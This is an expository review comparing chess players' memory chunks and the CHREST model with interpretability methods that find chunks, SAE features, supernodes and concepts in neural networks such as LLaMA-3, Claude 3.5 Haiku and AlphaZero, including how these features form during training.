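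Another difference is that a master gets from a chunk to its pieces unaided, whereas in board reconstruction the analyst converts entries into pieces, using a list compiled from 1,000 games in which the correct answers were known. The network may never turn a castled-king entry back into a king and three pawns, and this step is unnecessary if later layers can use the entry directly.

The control conditions differ as well. Chase and Simon tested the same players on scrambled boards and showed that the master's advantage depended on familiar arrangements. Karvonen and colleagues scrambled the network's weights but kept the games the same, which showed that the board information depended on training but couldn't show whether the entries also depend on familiar arrangements. Games made of random legal moves would help test this. Entries for single pieces should work about as well on those games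 as on real ones, whereas entries for formations should activate less and less often as the familiar groups break up.

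## Can groups of neurons or features that recur together be called chunks?

An analyst who examines features one at a time will miss a formation that the network represents as several separate activations, even if they regularly occur together. Some researchers therefore look for patterns across groups of neurons or features. Wu and colleagues search the raw activity of a network's neurons for recurring states, which they call chunks. Others group features that a method such as an SAE has already found, usually without referring to psychology.

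Wu and colleagues base their search on the reflection hypothesis, the idea that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data. For example, if a phrase recurs in the text, the activity should pass through roughly the same states each time.

### A ball around an average state

To define a chunk, Wu and colleagues take a layer with $d$ neurons and choose some subset of them, $C$. They write $\mathbf{h}_C$ for the activity of those neurons at one moment and $\overline{\mathbf{h}}_C$ for their average activity over the occasions when the pattern occurs. The present activity belongs to the chunk if

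$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_C - \overline{\mathbf{h}}_C \rVert_2^2}{d} \le \Delta$$

The numerator sums the squared differences between the current activity and the average, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference allowed. Geometrically, the chunk is a ball around the average state, and neurons outside $C$ can have any level of activity.

A chunk under this definition resembles a chess chunk in two ways. It covers only part of the network's activity, as a chess chunk covers only part of the board, and it either matches completely or not at all. But only one of the three extraction methods, population averaging, produces units that fit the definition exactly.

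Discrete sequence chunking is a method for very small networks. It sorts each neuron's activity levels into a few clusters and numbers the clusters, so that a string of digits, one per neuron, describes the state of the network. In one network with 12 neurons, the letter A produced the state 221103343111 and the letter B produced 213211131132. The method then merges states that often follow one another.

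Suppose the network reads a sequence in which ABCD occurs three times among Es. For simplicity, let each letter stand for the state it produces. In each round, the method merges one pair that occurs at least three times. When pairs tie, it merges the one that comes first.

| Round | Merge | Sequence of states | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | E E A B C D E E E A B C D E A B C D E | 19 |
| 1 | A + B | E E (AB) C D E E E (AB) C D E (AB) C D E | 16 |
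| 2 | AB + C | E E (ABC) D E E E (ABC) D E (ABC) D E | 13 |
| 3 | ABC + D | E E (ABCD) E E E (ABCD) E (ABCD) E | 10 |

The most common state, here E, is not allowed to merge with anything, so the process stops after the third round. The real method can merge several pairs per round. Text compression uses the same principle. This kind of chunk is a run of states over time, whereas the pieces in a chess chunk are all on the board at once.

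Population averaging suits larger networks, but someone has to supply labels. The researcher marks every place where a word such as "cheese" occurs, averages the activity at those places, and keeps the neurons that always stay within a set tolerance of their average. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, and that over three occurrences of "cheese" their activities are:

- 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the first neuron
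- −0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for the second
- −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 for the third

The averages are 1.0, 0 and −0.5. With a tolerance of 0.15, the method selects the first and third neurons. The largest deviation at any occurrence is $(0.1^2 + 0.1^2)/3$, or about 0.007, which becomes the limit $\Delta$. If the activities at some new word are 1.05, 3.0 and −0.45, the method detects "cheese", because the two selected neurons are close to their averages and it ignores the second. Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and keep the one that best separates the word from other words in the training passage.

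A neuron whose activity hardly changes from text to text would also pass the tolerance test, so the chosen neurons do not necessarily carry information about cheese.

Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of $K$ typical states, $\mathbf{D}_1$ to $\mathbf{D}_K$, by making this loss as small as possible over $M$ activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\,\max_{k}\;\frac{\mathbf{D}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_m}{\lVert \mathbf{D}_k \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_m \rVert}$$

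The fraction is the cosine similarity between an entry and an activation. Only the best-matching entry counts for each activation, so training pulls each entry towards the activations for which it is the best match. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes this as finding clusters. The entries cover all the neurons in the layer. There is no limit $\Delta$, so every activation gets a best match even if the match is poor.

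### Small networks that read letters

Wu and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. These networks had 12 hidden neurons and learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among stretches of up to 20 Es. Wu and colleagues used discrete sequence chunking to turn the hidden states into strings, and a lookup table from string to letter then correctly identified every letter in the test sequences. A published sample of the table has one string for each of A, B, C and D, and 12 for E. They suggest that the network uses different states for Es in different contexts.

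Recurring states alone do not show that a network has learned anything. A recurrent network computes each state from the current letter and the previous state. If the influence of older letters fades, the same run of letters will produce nearly the same states even with random weights. The comparison between trained and untrained networks is therefore the most important of these experiments.

For this comparison, the sequences contained three words, AB, ABCD and CDAB, among Es. CD ends one word and begins another, so a network must keep track of the context to predict the next letter well. Over ten runs, trained networks had more distinct states and more recurring chunks than untrained ones. The number of chunks needed to divide up a trained network's activity was close to the true number of words in the sequence. The untrained networks' activity was more regular and needed fewer chunks.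 Training had evidently created separate states for contexts that an untrained network treats alike.

This supports a more specific version of the reflection hypothesis, in which a network's activity repeats because its input repeats, and training adds distinctions that help with prediction. The match with the data was not exact, since the dictionaries of chunks were larger than the real vocabulary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have several chunks for one word, or that the method may have used too many clusters. In another experiment, they built longer words by joining shorter ones, and found more and larger chunks as the vocabulary grew.

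They also changed the networks' states directly, which they call grafting. In one test, they replaced the hidden state with the one that normally follows A, B or C, and supplied the next letter of the word as input. The network then predicted C, D or E, as if it had read the earlier letters.

In a more ambitious test, Wu and colleagues examined whether grafting could help a network reuse what it had learned. They trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then on a new word, ABCDLMN. After D, the old vocabulary leads a network to predict E, but the new word continues with L. In one network, they replaced the state at D with the one that normally occurs at K in JKLMN, and this network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other. Changing only the input letter did not help. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, however, because the graft supplied the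 correct prediction exactly where the network would otherwise have gone wrong. The experiment shows that a stored state can be reused when someone puts it in the right place, but a network that chunked as people do would have to find that place itself.

### Words and stories in language models

Wu and colleagues then applied population averaging to LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer at each point in the text. They found groups of neurons for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" that detected the words in a new passage, with few false alarms in any layer. They extended the test to the 100 most common English words and to three models with different designs, T5, RWKV and Mamba. Words with a specific meaning were generally easier to detect than prepositions, probably because the model's state at a preposition varies with the kind of context, so the average doesn't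 closely match the state in any of them.

Detecting the current word is easy, however, because the word is in the model's input. Detection is usually perfect at layer 0, where the model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each piece of text. Wu and colleagues also looked for states that indicate a word up to two steps earlier or later, which better tests what the model remembers and predicts. They found such states, and the ones that predict a coming word involved fewer neurons.

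The test passage for the three food words also closely resembles the training passage. Both call cheese and cake "a match made in heaven", and both describe a graham cracker crust. A state that depends on the words around "cheesecake" could therefore still pass the test. A recipe, a news report and a dictionary entry would have tested the method much better.

Wu and colleagues report that population averaging detects these words better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does, but they didn't test the two methods on equal terms. They used labels to choose the most active SAE features for each word and to set the features' thresholds, then tested the features individually, whereas population averaging could combine thousands of neurons into one detector. Testing one feature at a time can be unfair because, as *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) points out, a grammatical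 category such as "noun" results from several kinds of linguistic property and need not match a single SAE feature.

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same labels and let both combine any number of components. Researchers could fit one linear probe to the neurons and another to all the SAE features, and test them alongside population averaging. In chess, probes trained on labels also beat the best single SAE features by a wide margin. The advantage of population averaging over single features may therefore come from the labels and the number of components rather than from treating the state as a chunk.

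Wu and colleagues tested whether population averaging could find chunks for the plan of a story, which is more abstract than a word. They wrote stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. They applied the method to the ends of sentences in 20 such stories and 13 that did not follow this plan, then tested the resulting chunks on 18 new stories that followed it and 15 that did not. The chunks were active only in the stories that followed the plan. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method detects narrative structure beyond words and grammar.

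That conclusion depends on how closely the other stories matched in subject and vocabulary, because the chunk might respond to the topic of buying and eating food rather than to the plan. Shuffling the sentences within each story would be a cleaner control because it would remove the plan but keep the same words, much like scattering the pieces of a chess position.

Wu and colleagues grafted a chunk in LLaMA-3 by setting its neurons, at one point in a prompt, to their average values for a word. Grafting the "cheese" chunk made the model more likely to write about cheese. When they instead set the chunk's neurons to zero, which they call freezing, the model could leave out the word even after a prompt designed to elicit it. They illustrate these effects with sample texts, but they don't give success rates or compare the effects with those of changing an equally large random group of neurons.

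Grafting shows that the copied activity can influence the output, but not that it works as a single unit, because copying the average state for "cheese" also copies any separate cheese-related features within it. Grafting only some of the neurons would help to distinguish these possibilities. Grafting half of them might have almost no effect if the network responds only to the whole state, but should have roughly half the effect if separate features add together.

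The unsupervised method had a harder task and did less well. Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries, each representing a typical state, for each layer of LLaMA-3 as it processed sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. In the tenth layer, the cosine similarity between an activation and its best entry was typically about 0.5, although predictable items such as start markers came close to 1. At a similarity of 0.5, even the best-scaled copy of the entry leaves $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%, of the activation's squared length unexplained. Varying the number of entries from 500 to 8,000 did not consistently improve the fit. Some entries still corresponded well to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns, so the clusters capture something about language.

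### Matching a whole state or adding up its parts

Describing each activation by one typical state also requires a separate dictionary entry for each combination of parts. Suppose a chess position has three regions, with ten common arrangements in each. A dictionary of whole positions needs $10^3 = 1{,}000$ entries, while one that adds together an entry for each region needs only 30. An SAE has this advantage because it approximates an activation as a sum of dictionary entries.

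Chess players combine chunks too. A position usually contains several, and players recognise each one as a whole. A master can recognise a castled king on one side of the board regardless of which familiar group is on the other. The balls in population averaging could work this way if each pattern had its own neurons.

Superposition makes that unlikely, because different features share the same neurons. In the "cheese" example, suppose a second concept adds 0.5 to the first neuron without changing what the network represents about cheese. When the other activity is at its average, the deviation rises to at least $0.5^2/3$, or 0.083, which is about 12 times the limit, so the method no longer detects "cheese". A method that models activity as a sum of features could attribute the extra 0.5 to the second concept and still detect "cheese".

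A template has a fixed core and open slots, which store details of the present position and connect them with the core. A ball with fixed values for some neurons and free values for the rest resembles a template only superficially, because the definition of a neural chunk ignores the free neurons and does not connect them with the chosen ones.

SAE features are not perfectly additive in practice either. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether active features behave like a bag of parts, where adding one part leaves the others in place. If they do, the features active for "shovel" should remain active when "yellow" comes before it. They built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and looked only at the activations on the noun.

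Adding the adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the noun's original features, and each further adjective increased the loss. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar results in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In artificial data built from known independent features, sufficiently large SAEs preserved the individual features when they were combined, so the method can behave additively when the data are additive.

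Counting features as either on or off may exaggerate how abrupt the change is. Among lost features that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% were near zero on the noun rather than strongly negative, so many may have changed only slightly. The network might also have finished using some of them before the layer where they disappeared. Bolik and colleagues consider two other explanations, interference between overlapping features and the replacement of general features by more specific ones, but argue that neither is enough.

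If the same features stayed active whichever adjectives came before "shovel", they would resemble the core of a template, and the features that changed with colour or size would resemble the contents of its slots. If a different set stayed active each time, there would be no fixed core. The overall rate at which features disappear doesn't distinguish between these cases, but sorting the same experiment's results by feature could.

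Bolik and colleagues also measured the similarity between two words by counting the active SAE features they share. This measure was no better than ordinary activations at recovering human categories such as "bird". It was also almost unrelated to people's judgements of typicality, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. A set of features can thus help describe the model without grouping things as people do.

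### Supernodes: groups made for one explanation

Researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer already have to group features. They often use an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to a particular output and how strongly each influenced the others. Even a short prompt can involve hundreds of features, many with similar meanings. Researchers combine features that play the same role into a supernode to make the graph small enough to understand.

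Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used supernodes to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated a group of features for Texas. This group and features for the word "capital" promoted the answer "Austin", although a more direct path from Dallas also contributed.

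Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups to improve the results. The examples are successes, though, and Lindsey and colleagues say that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

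The Texas supernode is a useful unit, but it isn't what chess psychologists call a chunk. Its features have related meanings and similar roles, whereas a castled-king chunk contains a king, a rook and pawns, each on its own square, and none can replace another. How features are grouped into supernodes also depends on what the analyst wants to explain. For the Dallas prompt, one might group features for several neighbouring states together and keep Texas separate, but a question about Oklahoma would need a different grouping.

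Automatic methods make the grouping less dependent on one analyst. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use a language model to write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. They record where each feature is most active across these prompts, and fixed rules assign the feature a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas a human analyst had placed 21 features into five.

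To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and activated those for another. With the human-made groups for Texas, the model's answer switched to "Austin" for 38 of the other 49 states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups. The groups for the other 49 states were automatic in both cases, because human-made ones existed only for the Dallas prompt. Random groups never produced the switch.

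They also tested their groups on three other kinds of question. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer.

| Question | Pairs tested | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
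| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case figures because the researchers tried several combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a suitable strength. They ran a similar search for the control features, so the large differences still indicate that the grouping matters. Wu and colleagues' grafting experiments in LLaMA-3 would benefit from controls like these. The low rate for painters shows that the method doesn't work equally well on every subject.

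Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method, in which a language model writes a short description of each feature and then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, this produced a group for the intermediate state or country. In another test, a language model had to use a group's description to pick the group's feature out of ten. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human-made groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because their features were grouped by similar descriptions. When the language model instead had to identify texts that activate the group's features, the scores were almost equal, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

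*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by what causes their activity and what effect they have. The study used individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of learned features. For each neuron, the researchers calculated how much every input word contributed to its activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of every likely next word. Two neurons score high only if they are similar in both respects. Their combined score for a prompt is the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the similarity of their inputs, $b$ is the similarity of their effects, and negative values count as zero. Inputs with a similarity of 0.9 and effects with a similarity of 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

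This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 64 groups, essentially none of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for three standard clustering methods. When Arora and colleagues set one group associated with Dallas and Texas to zero, the probability Llama gave "Austin" for the Dallas question fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Setting most of the other groups to zero had little effect.

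These methods identify groups that do the same job, which makes them good for explaining an answer. The intervention results are better evidence that the groups matter than any resemblance to human memory would be. To find something closer to a chess chunk, researchers need to group features that do different jobs but regularly occur together.

### Groups that are active together

*Anatomy of Post-Training* offers a direct way of finding such groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each SAE feature is active in each sample of the text used to train the SAE. It then calculates how much knowing about one feature reveals about another:

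$$\text{score}(g,h) = \frac{H_g + H_h - H_{gh}}{\sqrt{H_g\,H_h}}$$

$H_g$ and $H_h$ measure how unpredictable features $g$ and $h$ are on their own, and $H_{gh}$ measures how unpredictable the pair is. The numerator is the mutual information of the two features. If they are unrelated, $H_{gh}$ equals $H_g + H_h$ and the score is 0. If they always appear together, all three quantities are equal and the score is 1.

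If two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 samples, and both are active in 80, the score is 0.55. Chance alone would give an overlap of only about 10 samples. Mutual information also rises when two features occur together less often than chance predicts, but this effect is small for rare features. If these two never appeared in the same sample, the score would be about 0.03.

The method keeps the top 1% of pairs and treats them as links in a network. A standard algorithm then finds communities, which are sets of features with many strong links to each other and few to other features. Removing communities with fewer than four features left 814.

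This is very close to Gobet and colleagues' definition of a chunk, which also depends on strong associations inside the group and weak ones outside it. But the associations here are statistics that researchers calculated from a collection of text. Two features may appear together because the things they represent appear together, even if the network stores no connection between them. If each sample is a whole passage, two features could end up in the same group without ever being active at the same word.

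Grouping features by the similarity of their directions puts together features that are likely to have similar meanings, but it can separate features that often occur together. A chess model could represent a king on g1 and a pawn on h2 by two directions at right angles, although the two pieces appear together in thousands of games. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compared features by which pieces of text tend to occur together near their strongest activations. This produced groups for heavily punctuated text, particular languages and code, which grouping by direction did not recover.

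Some groups may never appear because the SAE has already merged their members. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, a method trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. A castled king could therefore appear as one entry or as several linked entries, depending on the games and the SAE, even if the network treated the formation the same way.

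Chess would allow a direct comparison with people. Researchers could group a chess model's single-piece SAE features by how often they are active together, and compare the groups with the pawn chains and castled kings that Chase and Simon found in their master's recall. Some agreement would be likely even if the model stored no formations, because the features and the master's chunks both reflect which pieces stand together in real games. A better test would activate the features for four of the five pieces in a castled position and check whether later layers also represent the fifth. A master who recognises the formation can fill in a missing pawn, and a network that stored the group as a unit should be able to do something similar.

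## How are chess chunks and network features formed?

A master can fill in a missing pawn in front of a castled king because they have seen the same pieces together in many earlier games. Repetition also shapes a chess network and the dictionary of features that a researcher later fits to the network's activations. But the master, the network and the dictionary learn by different procedures and for different purposes, so the same arrangement of pieces can mean something different in each.

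### Growing a tree of tests

Nobody has observed a chunk forming in a player's memory. The most detailed account of how it might happen is CHREST, a computer model of human learning. Its steps and timings are hypotheses, which researchers test by comparing the program's recall with people's.

*Five Seconds or Sixty?* describes how CHREST moves a simulated eye over positions from master games. Wherever the eye stops, the program takes in every piece within two squares, an area of at most 25 squares. To choose the next stop, it first tries a square where the largest chunk recognised so far might continue. If that fails, it can follow an attack or a defence, look at a conspicuous piece, or move to a part of the board it hasn't visited.

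At each stop, the program sorts the pieces in view through a tree called a discrimination net. Each branch tests for a particular piece on a particular square, and each node stores a pattern, which is the program's version of a chunk. The program follows the branches that match the board as far as it can, then compares the pieces in view with the pattern at the node it reaches. If the pattern is correct but incomplete, the program extends it, which takes 2 seconds of simulated time. If the pattern conflicts with the board, the program adds a new branch and node, which takes 8 seconds.

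Gobet and Simon give a castled king as an example of a chunk, with the king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. If the simulated eye stops on g2, all five pieces are within range. The table shows how the program might learn them, assuming each extension adds one piece and ignoring anything else in view.

| Pieces in view | Pattern at the node reached | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
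| King g1, pawns f2, g2 and h2, knight f3 | Pawns f2 and g2 | Adds the pawn on h2 | 2 s |
| The same | Pawns f2, g2 and h2 | Adds the king | 2 s |
| The same | King and three pawns | Adds the knight | 2 s |
| The same, but with the h-pawn on h3 | All five pieces, with the h-pawn on h2 | Adds a branch and node for the new version | 8 s |

The program now has two chunks for two very similar formations. It would need more nodes for a king on b1 behind its own three pawns, because the tests refer to specific squares. This is why the program recalled less from mirrored boards.

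A chunk can become a template once it has at least five pieces and more than three of the nodes below it share the same kind of information. For example, if four nodes below the castled-king chunk each add a white bishop on a different square, the program gives that chunk a slot for a white bishop. Gobet and Simon chose the threshold of three arbitrarily.

They also published one of the templates that CHREST learned. It has a fixed core of 13 pieces, including white pawns on g2 and h2, and in their example its slots hold five more, including the white king on g1. A player would probably say that the king belongs with those pawns, but the program did not store it in the core. Which pieces form the core depends on which pieces varied in the games the program scanned.

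### How fast people learn

In the model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while building a template takes at least several minutes and possibly much longer. The estimate of 8 seconds to form a new chunk comes from experiments on verbal learning, so chess provides a separate test of it.

Gobet and Simon ran such a test with 20 players, who saw positions for between 1 and 60 seconds. Random positions are the most useful here because they contain few familiar groups, so most of what a player gains from extra time should come from new learning. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

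$$P = 100 - B\,e^{-c(t-1)}$$

$P$ is the percentage of pieces recalled after $t$ seconds, $100 - B$ is the percentage recalled after one second, and $c$ sets how quickly recall rises after that. On random positions, the fitted curve rises from 19% after one second to about 72% after a minute for masters, and from 9% to about 36% for Class A players. The corresponding CHREST curves rise from 18% to 62% with 300,000 nodes, and from 13% to 46% with 500 nodes.

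The model therefore learns at roughly the right speed. After a minute, the gap between strong and weak players is 36 points for people but only 16 for the program. The human curves are noisy because each player saw only one random position at each viewing time, but masters may learn unfamiliar positions in ways that CHREST cannot. The program tests only for pieces on squares, and Gobet and Simon accept that people presumably also notice threats and plans.

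In *Is Experts' Knowledge Modular?*, Gobet used the five relations from the 1973 study, such as defence and adjacency, to check whether the program's chunks also have realistic contents. When the program recalled game positions, 0.9% of pairs of consecutive pieces within a chunk shared none of these relations, compared with 25.4% of pairs that straddled a chunk boundary. For players, the figures were 5.2% and 19.0%. The agreement is encouraging, but the program's design guarantees some of it, because a program that looks at small areas of the board will mostly group pieces that stand close together.

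Gobet and Simon's simulations also show that each new chunk adds less to recall than the one before. The program's recall rose with the logarithm of the number of nodes, which accounted for more than 98% of the variation. Growing from 500 nodes to 5,000 therefore added about as many percentage points as growing from 5,000 to 50,000, but at 8 seconds per node, the first stage takes 10 hours and the second takes 100. Presumably the program learns common patterns early, and the later ones are useful on fewer boards. This relationship was measured only in the program, since nobody can count the chunks in a person's memory.

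At 8 seconds per chunk, a master would have needed only about 110 hours to store 50,000 chunks, yet reaching professional level takes nearly ten years. The 8-second figure can't explain this on its own, because players also have to encounter the patterns, retain them and learn how to respond to them.

### Two people who did not know the rules

Most studies of chess memory compare people who already differ in skill. Gobet and Jackson's *In Search of Templates* instead followed two psychology students, CE and JD, who did not know the rules of chess when the study began.

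In each of 15 sessions, the students studied 20 positions from master games for 90 seconds each and rebuilt every one on a computer. They then took a test with 20 positions, 16 from games and four random, each shown for five seconds.

Recall of the game positions followed a power function, $y = aN^b$, where $N$ is the session number. For CE, $a$ was 18.1 and $b$ was 0.24. Doubling the number of sessions therefore multiplies recall by $2^{0.24}$, or about 1.18, whether from one session to two or from seven to 14, so progress is fast at first and then slows. Gobet and Jackson ran CHREST twice, giving it the positions and training time that each student had. The table shows the values of the fitted curves at the first and last sessions.

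| | Recall, session 1 | Recall, session 15 | Largest chunk, session 1 | Largest chunk, session 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 18% | 35% | 4.2 pieces | 8.0 pieces |
| CHREST for CE | 19% | 32% | 3.5 pieces | 7.5 pieces |
| JD | 18% | 42% | 5.6 pieces | 9.1 pieces |
| CHREST for JD | 29% | 37% | 5.0 pieces | 6.7 pieces |

The program matched CE well. For JD, it started too high, learned too slowly and formed chunks that were too small. The students and the program hardly improved at recalling random positions. Both students nearly always recalled three chunks or fewer in the tests, as template theory predicts, so they improved by making their chunks larger.

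Gobet and Jackson did not adjust the program's parameters to improve the fit, but they changed how it started, because a beginner can't take in "pawn on g4" as a single item. The program first had to learn "pawn", then the column and then the row. The students showed no sign of working this way. They often didn't know what a piece was called, and they talked about shapes, such as chains of pawns.

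By the end, CHREST had learned 4,772 chunks and 107 templates in CE's version, and 5,811 chunks and 111 templates in JD's. Its templates matched about half of the students' larger groups in training and about 30% in the tests, but a match required only four pieces in common, and most of the matching pieces belonged to the templates' fixed cores. Slots distinguish a template from a large chunk, but for most templates, CE placed no pieces that the program would have put in a slot. The study is therefore better evidence that beginners form large groups than that they form templates.

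Part of the improvement in the learning curve may be memory for particular boards, because four of the 16 game positions in each test had also appeared in training.

A good fit also doesn't show that people learn the way the program does. Gobet and Jackson describe an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma and Laine, in which two novices studied 500 positions and improved their recall from about 15% to between 40% and 50%. Saariluoma and Laine compared two simple learning programs and found that grouping pieces by how often they occur together fitted the data better than grouping them by closeness. Gobet later showed that CHREST, which relies on closeness, fitted the same data equally well. CHREST's one advantage was that it also reproduced a slight improvement on random positions.

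The students formed chunks of eight or nine pieces without knowing how any piece moves, which is the most useful result for a comparison with networks. They can't have grouped the pieces by what those pieces could do in a game. A person can thus form a chunk by learning which pieces usually stand where, without understanding why.

### Adjusting every weight at once

A chess network has no tree to extend. Its knowledge is in its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next. They start at random values, and training changes them by gradient descent. The network makes predictions for a batch of positions, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong they are, and the training program updates every weight $w$ by the same rule:

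$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the change in the weight. If the fraction is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, the weight decreases by 0.1.

Suppose castled kings help the network predict which attacks will fail. Each training batch that contains some of them adjusts millions of weights in ways that make the formation slightly easier to use. Other patterns in the batch affect the same weights, and these effects add up or cancel out. The network does not store the castled king at a single moment or in a single place.

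AlphaZero learned in this way from games against itself. Its network was trained to predict the winner of each game and the moves that a search procedure preferred. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or 4.1 billion positions in all. Training used at most 30 positions per game on average, so it required at least 136 million games, compared with the 36,500 that a person would see by studying ten games a day for ten years.

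### When chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues made one of the first attempts to find when chess concepts appear in a network during training. They took positions from 100,000 human games, ran them through AlphaZero at many stages of its training, and fitted a linear probe for every combination of concept, layer and stage. The positions stayed the same, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from changes in the network. Some of the concepts were parts of the formula that Stockfish 8 uses to score positions, and the researchers programmed another 116.

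Many concepts started to become easier to read from AlphaZero's network at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training, when it had processed 131 million positions. Stockfish's overall score was hard to read before 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes in the middle of the network explained more than 75% of the variation in this score, and accuracy stopped improving at about 128,000 steps.

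The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a few human concepts. Material, the balance of pieces on each side, became useful for predicting the evaluation at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000. This order looks similar to that of human beginners, who also learn the value of the pieces early.

Before he saw any of the measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions by reading games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost material to the version at 32,000. The version at 64,000 understood king safety better than the one at 32,000, and the version at 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would succeed.

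The timing was similar in a second training run, which suggests that it wasn't due to chance. But chance did affect some of what AlphaZero learned. After a million steps, two of four runs strongly preferred one standard reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, while the other two preferred another. According to chess theory, the two replies are about equally good.

These dates show when a weighted sum of activations could predict a concept. The network could contain the information earlier in a form that a weighted sum could not detect, or it could represent something that only correlates with the concept. How simple a concept seems to a person is also a poor guide to when it becomes predictable. Litman points out that the "bishop pair", where a player still has both bishops, was easiest to predict very late in training.

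The probes failed more often on concepts involving pawns than on other concepts, although chains of pawns are among the clearest chunks in human recall. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of how the probes were designed. A penalty made each probe use only a small share of the 16,384 activations in a layer, so it could miss information spread over many squares. AlphaZero may therefore have represented pawn structures in a form that these probes could not detect.

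### Following features through training

Probes require researchers to choose concepts in advance. Researchers could avoid this by training an SAE on each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one stage of training) and following features from one checkpoint to the next. But separately trained SAEs number their entries differently and learn partly different features, so matching features between them is unreliable.

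A crosscoder solves the matching problem by training one dictionary on all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to the Pythia language models, whose developers released copies from throughout training. For a piece of text $x$, the crosscoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a}^t(x) + \mathbf{b}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^t(x) = W^t_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(x) + \mathbf{b}^t$$

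Here $\mathbf{a}^t(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^t(x)$ is its approximation. The list of strengths $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the same for every checkpoint, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are learned during training. Each entry has a separate arrow for each checkpoint, and the arrows can differ in length.

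The sparsity penalty increases with arrow length, so training shrinks an entry's arrow at any checkpoint where the entry does not help to rebuild the activation. If the arrow has lengths of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints, the feature probably formed mainly between the second and the third.

Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Some features were present from the start and faded later. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Feature directions also turned by nearly 90 degrees at that point. Before then, the models seem to have learned mainly how often words and pairs of words occur.

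Some features appeared abruptly and others grew slowly. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the previous word or word fragment formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that depend on wider context formed mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features that another language model rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only .31.

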